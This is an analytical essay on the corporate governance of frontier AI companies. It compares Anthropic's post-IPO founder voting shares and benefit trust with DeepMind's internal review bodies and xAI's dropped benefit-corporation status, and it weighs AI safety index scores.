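The founders have a lot of power for how little of the company they own. Amodei's stake of about 2% was among the smallest of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share.

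The pledge reduces but does not remove the founders' financial interest in the company. At $83 a share, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, so a founder who gave away 80% would still have $4 billion. The trustees have no financial stake.

### When the founders disagree

The company that owns the Class F share has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, noticed that the filing left out Mann, who is usually counted as an eighth founder. Anthropic replied that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

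A majority of the founders still in the group decides how to cast the Class F vote, so at first any four of the seven can decide it. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, this can happen only if somebody abstains, but if one founder left, the remaining six could split three to three. If the Class A holders then voted 70% to 30% for a proposal, the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote would divide into about 35.1% for and 15% against. The proposal would pass by 70% to 30% overall, so the public would in effect decide the outcome.

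As founders leave, fewer of them are needed to cast the vote. Three can cast it when five remain, and two can when three remain. At that point, the Amodei siblings could control most of the general votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

The share lapses once the group has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Five founders must leave before that happens, which might take decades. The board will then divide into three classes of similar size, with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If each class included one director whom the trust did not choose, dissatisfied investors could replace only one director a year. Most large American companies have given up staggered terms because they make boards less responsive to stockholders.

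### Directors for the trust, general votes for the founders

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' 50.1% and the trust's power to elect a majority of the board apply to different votes. The trust alone elects four of the seven directors. The founders' 50.1% counts in the elections for the other three seats and in nearly everything else that stockholders decide.

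Until the listing, preferred stockholders had their own board seat, which Yasmin Razavi held. The founders now control the elections for that seat and for the Amodeis' two seats, so investors can sit on the board only if the founders or the trust choose them.

Neither the trust nor the founders can make every decision alone. If the trust filled its four seats and all four of its directors voted to delay a model, the founders could not use the Class F share to vote them out, because only the trust can normally remove them. If the trust wanted stockholders to pass a resolution, it would need the founders' votes, because the Class T share carries no general vote. A sale of the company would normally need the approval of both the board and the stockholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders could block a sale that the other wanted.

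The trust's majority also gives it less influence over the company's daily decisions than it might seem to. Popular AI reports that Anthropic's filing denied the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas and could not recall an "explicit mandate" that the company defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model. This fits Anthropic's safety policy, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide and the board hears afterwards. A board can take over a decision from executives only if it learns about it in time.

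The listing brought one useful addition, a safety and risk committee of the board. Its first members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. According to loops, the trust chose both.

The trust has also made it easier for a founder to influence the board. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" from some of its independence rules, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its directors. According to KSL, the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the nominating and corporate governance committee. The trust doesn't need this committee's permission to choose its own directors, so the damage is limited. Still, Anthropic could have given the place to an independent director, as most listed companies must.

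### Who can end the trust now

Under the old rules in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders could change the trust's protections only with 85% of all votes or the approval of three groups voting separately. In a later version of the certificate, loops found that by October 2026 even turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent.

Anthropic's five current classes of stock include none of the three groups in the old rule, so the rule must have been changed or dropped. The first-round investors could once block a change when the groups voted separately, but they no longer have a class of their own.

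Mowshowitz read the October filing closely and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". This is plausible, but the cover of Anthropic's prospectus does not confirm it. Class E stock gives employees a vote on "certain limited matters", but the cover does not list those matters or the majorities required. Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure is very difficult and needs substantial agreement from a variety of parties. This matches Mowshowitz's summary if the parties are the founders and the employees, but the summary is too strong if public stockholders, the board or the trustees must also agree. The exact majorities could also make a large difference.

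Outside investors are in a much weaker position, whatever majorities are required. They have at most 49.9% of any general stockholder vote, so they cannot end the trust while the founders vote to keep it. Fried and Reiter saw the termination power as something investors held over the guardians, but investors cannot use it alone as long as the Class F share exists.

Investors would also find it harder to protect the trust. Before the listing, a change needed 85% of all votes, so holders of slightly more than 15% could have blocked it. If Anthropic had kept that requirement, blocking a change would now take about 30% of the Class A shares, because Class A carries only 49.9% of the votes. The founders, starting with 50.1%, would need the support of 70% of Class A to reach 85%.

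If a bare majority of general votes were enough, the founders could end the trust without the employees. On Mowshowitz's reading, then, the employees' vote gives the trust extra protection. The founders would have to persuade the employees, who might well refuse, since they joined a company that advertised its caution and some of them work on safety.

But the lock is only as strong as the company's culture, and a backstop is supposed to work without relying on that culture. Anthropic's managers decide whom to hire, so over time they also decide who votes, and rapid growth would speed this up. Employees who own ordinary shares would also have money at stake if the trustees slowed the company down.

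The vote would be most dangerous to the trust in a crisis like OpenAI's. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had no formal role, but they beat the board by threatening in a letter to leave for Microsoft. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff could join the founders and lawfully end the board majority that had dismissed their chief executive. A vote would at least do less damage than a mass resignation. If it were secret, employees could side with the board without their colleagues knowing, which was not possible at OpenAI once most of the staff had signed the letter.

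Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T stock. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the stock, directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". Anthropic said it aimed to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The protection is weak because a public benefit corporation's directors have wide freedom to balance its purpose against profit, and the new holder of the stock could choose most of them.

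### Anthropic's reasons and its warnings to investors

Anthropic wrote in its October filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Two people familiar with the plan had earlier said that giving the founders extra votes was meant to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

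Their argument has some force. In Hart and Zingales's model of amoral drift, a bidder who cares only about money can buy a company whose owners would have voted against the damage he plans to do. Such a bidder could now buy every Class A share of Anthropic and still have only 49.9% of the general votes. An activist investor like Nelson Peltz, who pressed Unilever over Ben & Jerry's, could complain about Anthropic's caution but could not win a seat on its board unless the founders or the trust backed him.

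The same protection also works against investors who want more caution. Suppose a group of pension funds proposed that Anthropic restore its old promise not to release models without adequate safeguards. The proposal could fail even if every Class A holder except the founders voted for it. Hart and Zingales thought stockholder votes were the best way to let owners act on their conscience, but at Anthropic such a vote can now pass only if the founders agree.

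Anthropic warned buyers of its Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. Investors were not deterred. As of 17 November, the plan was for the company and existing holders to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day they sold 980 million at $83, and the shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading.

Buyers may have been used to such terms. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so this doesn't prove that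 limiting stockholders' power makes companies perform better. But Anthropic's sale undermines the excuse that an AI company must give investors power to raise money. OpenAI, which is planning its own listing, will find it harder to use that excuse with the attorneys general.

### Suppliers, lawsuits and the scholars' doubts

The founders' votes do not protect Anthropic from pressure through its contracts. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in the listing and Broadcom, which leases chips to the company, bought about $1 billion. Anthropic still needs equipment from both, and they can ask for something in return without a seat on its board.

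The cash slightly weakens their hold on Anthropic. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more under certain conditions. Its purchase gave Anthropic $10 billion of that, which Google might otherwise have withheld, and left the other $10 billion conditional. Adding the $117 billion to the $131 billion Mowshowitz counted in October gives about $248 billion, minus whatever the company has spent since. That covers less than a third of its roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, but it would let the board withstand a dispute for longer.

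The listing also makes it far easier for stockholders to sue over the balance between profit and the public benefit. The minimum holding required to sue is lower for listed companies, at $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. This lower minimum applies both to stockholders who think Anthropic is too careful and to those who think it is not careful enough, but the law gives directors so much discretion that either group would probably lose.

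Anthropic now has to publish what other listed companies publish, as Tallarita wanted AI companies to do. It files regular accounts and must disclose risks that could affect its share price, which is how the public learned in November that it had met its own threshold. It has done less to meet his other demand, that outsiders be able to enforce its safety promises. Outsiders can sue more easily, but only if they own stock, and their votes count for less than before. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) and Tallarita discussed what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

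Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". He also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thought could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Since the listing, the arrangement also depends on the character of seven founders, whom nobody outside their group can replace.

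### More power for the people under supervision

The trust exists in case the intentions of Anthropic's leaders fail. Investors used to be a third party in any dispute between the trustees and those leaders. They had a director on the board and could have refused to help the founders end the trust, though the trustees couldn't rely on them because they had their own reasons to want Anthropic to move fast. Investors can no longer do much for either side. The founders now control three board seats, win nearly every general vote and, if Mowshowitz is right, need only the support of Anthropic's employees to overrule the trust.

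A defender of the listing would say that the founders are the least likely to give up the mission, because they started the company for it and are giving away most of their wealth. On this view, the danger comes later, from successors who never shared the founders' original worries, and by then the Class F share will have lapsed. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. If he is right, the trust would have the most power when it had the least reason to rely on the executives.

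That timetable may be too slow if AI becomes dangerous quickly. Anthropic said on 10 November that it expected AI to help double the pace of its research. If it is right, many of the most dangerous decisions may come in the next few years, while all seven founders still hold their votes. These founders were in charge when the company gave up its promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards. They may have been right, but a backstop has to allow for the possibility that they were wrong.

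Anthropic could fix much of this by extending a rule it already has. When the founders are deadlocked, their share of the vote follows the votes of Class A, and the company could require the same in any vote on the trust's future. Investors would then regain some of the power they had before the listing, so these votes would need a high threshold, perhaps the old 85%, to stop investors from ending the trust over a single quarter of lost sales. The founders would keep control of everything else, including the three board seats that the trust does not fill.

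## DeepMind and xAI: safeguards that a parent or founder could withdraw

At DeepMind and xAI, the people the safeguards were meant to restrain also decided whether to keep them. Google needed nobody's agreement to refuse DeepMind independence, and no guardian could object when xAI gave up its public purpose. By contrast, Anthropic's founders need at least their employees' agreement to end the trust, if Mowshowitz is right.

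### An ethics board with secret members

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, for $600 million in January 2014. The sale came with a promise of an ethics board, which Tallarita describes as independent. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google about the board, but DeepMind would not say who its members were, what they discussed or whether they had officially met. The newspaper's only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said that the company had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". He added that it was "an internal board".

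Hassabis may have meant only that the board's work was confidential. But outsiders could not tell whether its members were independent of Google, and there seems to be no public record of the board changing any decision.

It is also hard to see who would have enforced the promise. Normally only the parties to a sale can sue over its terms. DeepMind's investors had sold their stakes and left, and founders who stayed would have had to sue their employer. Google has not published the terms, so the public does not know what the board could do or whether any part of the promise still binds the company.

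### The bid for independence

DeepMind's senior managers evidently did not think the board was enough. They negotiated with Google for years over an independent legal structure for their sensitive research, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

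Google's refusal was understandable, because the managers were asking it to give up control of research it was paying for. Independence might not have freed DeepMind from commercial pressure. A separate laboratory would have needed money for computing, and OpenAI's nonprofit had already had to create a for-profit subsidiary to raise such money.

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google needed their agreement and their investors' to buy the company. Delaware's attorney general had similar power over OpenAI before it converted, and used it to obtain detailed public conditions. DeepMind obtained a board, but Google never had to describe it.

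Google later tied DeepMind more closely to its business. In April 2023 it merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to "significantly accelerate" progress, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023).

### Reviewers who work for Google

Google DeepMind now relies on several internal review bodies. According to its *Responsibility & Safety* page, the Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president Helen King, checks projects against Google's AI principles. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which works on extreme risks from future systems. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that a Launch Review forum approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors makes recommendations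 to the parent's board and management.

These people are probably better placed to notice a problem than Anthropic's trustees are. Legg has spent his career on the subject, and the reviewers work alongside the people who build the models. The Launch Review forum can also refuse to approve a release, which the trustees cannot do. But the reviewers get their authority from the company they review. If Google's leaders want a model released, they can presumably overrule the forum or change its members.

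Google DeepMind's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) named the bodies that might review such risks, but the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published that April, no longer names them.

| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
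| Who reviews severe risks | Bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council and two other named councils | "the appropriate governance function" |
| When approval is necessary | Before general public release | Before external releases and high-risk internal uses, with an exception for some low-risk releases |
| AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
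| What a response plan may include | Putting release or further development on hold | The description of response plans does not mention a hold |

Requiring approval before high-risk internal uses is an improvement, because a dangerous model can do harm inside a company before any customer sees it. The new research threshold is worse. It relies on the word "substantially", which has no agreed value, so nobody could check Google's claims against it. METR could check Anthropic's claims because Anthropic's threshold includes a number.

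A staff member at the research centre GovAI gave a similarly mixed review in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed stronger security and a new set of thresholds for less severe dangers, but objected that Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google also lets its reviewers consider what competitors have already released. If other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, the reviewers may conclude that Google's model adds little risk. Anthropic's board and trust must both approve any risk report that relies heavily on this argument, whereas Google's unnamed "governance function" can accept the argument as it would any other.

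In one public lapse, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, Fortune reported in April 2025. An expert on AI governance called the report "meager". An outside guardian might have insisted on a fuller report before the release, but such a guardian may not hear of a release in advance. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's nonprofit board when the company released ChatGPT, and she learned of the release from Twitter.

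### xAI's fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk's company xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its impact. Delaware requires neither outside assessment nor publication.

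CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada state records, that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by 9 May 2024, after about fourteen months. Musk had first sued OpenAI only two months earlier, accusing it of betraying its mission. He could reply that OpenAI had taken charitable donations and xAI had not. But that difference also explains why he could drop xAI's public purpose so easily. xAI was not a charity that an attorney general could act to protect, and it didn't need the consent of a foundation or trust.

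The public learned that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status about fifteen months after the change, and only because journalists checked the records. The change may have made little practical difference, since a benefit corporation's duties are so loose. If the company's public benefit purpose had regularly constrained it, someone outside xAI would probably have noticed the change sooner.

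In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* calls the business "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)". No legal commitment to a public purpose is known to have survived these changes. Google DeepMind still describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. But its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary business corporation, and no public document makes that mission legally binding.

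### Do companies with guardians get better safety ratings?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, regularly asks a panel of reviewers to grade the leading developers. It published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) in December and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) in July. The summer scores below come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

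| Company | Outside check on management | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust that elects most directors | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Foundation with a safety committee | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | None beyond its parent | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| xAI | None beyond its founder and, since February 2026, its parent | D (1.17) | F |

The two companies with guardians rank first and second in both editions, as defenders of guardians would predict, but the size of the gaps suggests that something else matters more. In December, the two companies without guardians, Google DeepMind and xAI, were 0.91 points apart, while Google DeepMind was only 0.59 points behind Anthropic, the leader.

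Meta, like xAI, has a founder in control and no guardian. In December it scored 1.10, slightly less than xAI. By the summer Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The lack of a guardian, which they share, cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions.

Using the index to test whether guardians work is also partly circular, because one of its six categories is governance and accountability. A company can earn points for having a guardian even if the guardian never does anything. If the categories counted equally, a 1.6-point lead in governance alone would account for OpenAI's whole advantage over Google DeepMind in the summer. Anthropic's advantage would require a 3.9-point lead, nearly the entire range from F to A, so Anthropic must have done better in other categories too. But the comparison between OpenAI and Google DeepMind provides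 very little evidence of what guardians achieve.

The index relies on public information and on what the companies tell the reviewers, which favours companies that disclose a lot. eWeek points out that the index's scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. Stelling and colleagues instead scored written safety policies, and warned that these may not reflect what companies do. One criterion was whether a company had an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this, and three companies not discussed here scored 25%. All the others scored zero, including Google DeepMind, xAI and, despite its foundation, OpenAI.

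The companies look more alike in their decisions, which are better evidence than their documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". All four had also once banned military uses of their technology, then reversed that position between 2024 and 2026. Reasonable people disagree about whether working with armed forces makes a company less safe. But on both questions, the two companies with guardians made much the same choices as the two without.

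Guardians may still have affected how the companies carried out these changes. Anthropic's trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI is known to have given an outsider such a power. But there is no public case in which one of these powers led to a safer decision than Google or xAI made in the same situation.

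### Leaders, money and culture

Founders who worry about AI are more likely to install guardians, hire safety researchers and publish test results. Anthropic might have come first in the index even without its trust, because the people who designed the trust also built the rest of the company. A fair test would remove one company's guardian and keep everything else the same. xAI comes closest to this, but both editions of the index appeared long after it dropped its benefit status, so they cannot show whether its practices got worse as a result. xAI fell to seventh place within months of its merger with SpaceX, when its owner, its competitors and probably its priorities were also changing.

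DeepMind's history shows how much can depend on one leader. Insiders told bdnews24 (2025) that Hassabis had worked against some efforts that might have earned Alphabet money. Around 2019 he turned down a joint venture with OpenAI on advanced AI. He also gave little priority to a project to use AI in financial trading, which had led to exploratory talks with the asset manager BlackRock. He may have preferred science to finance, so these were not necessarily safety decisions. But they show that an executive can resist commercial pressure for years, even without a guardian for the company's aims.

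The weakness of relying on Demis Hassabis became clear in August 2026, when he gave up running Google DeepMind and became its chairman. He said he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and that they must work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes competing explanations for Hassabis's move in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. Whichever is right, Google could replace the head of its laboratory without asking anybody outside the company. No trust or foundation could remove Kavukcuoglu if he were less careful than Hassabis, though it would be unfair to assume that he is.

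Google's wealth also complicates the comparison. It can pay for large testing and security teams that a smaller company could not afford, which might make it look safer whatever its governance. In August, it was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and some employees blamed low morale. A company in that position may cut corners, or it may release a model late because it is still fixing problems. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening, and even if they could, they would not learn much about what an ethics board would have done.

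### The case for an ordinary parent

Google's arrangement has advantages that the companies with guardians lack. Responsibility is clear, because Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. If a Gemini model causes a disaster, neither executive can claim that a separate foundation or trust had approved the safety decision. Google also avoids the risk of a fight like the one at OpenAI in November 2023.

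A rich parent company can also remove one of the main causes of drift, the need to raise money from outside investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly changed their structures or stock while raising money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports the view of Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that selling to Google gave DeepMind a parent that could pay for its work. A laboratory with secure funding can delay a model without worrying that its next investor will withdraw.

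The parent also has more to lose. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn $2 billion, with a 1% chance of an accident that leads to $300 billion in legal claims. The owners of an independent laboratory worth $100 billion can lose at most that amount, so their expected loss is $1 billion and they gain by releasing the model. A parent worth $2 trillion could have to pay the whole $300 billion if the courts can reach its money. Its expected loss would then be $3 billion, so it would do better to wait. An accident could also drive customers away from the parent's other products.

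This argument works best for accidents that a company can pay for. If the accident did $10 trillion of damage, the same parent could lose at most $2 trillion and would ignore the other $8 trillion. It might also avoid paying if the victims could not prove which model had harmed them. AI companies installed guardians mainly because of dangers on this scale, where the owner's fear of losing money is least adequate as a safeguard.

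Clear accountability also depends on whom the executives answer to. Pichai's board answers to stockholders, including Google's founders, who hold special voting shares. None of them has a legal duty to put safety first. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not in its purest financial interests. Google will be one of its investors and will supply its computing power.
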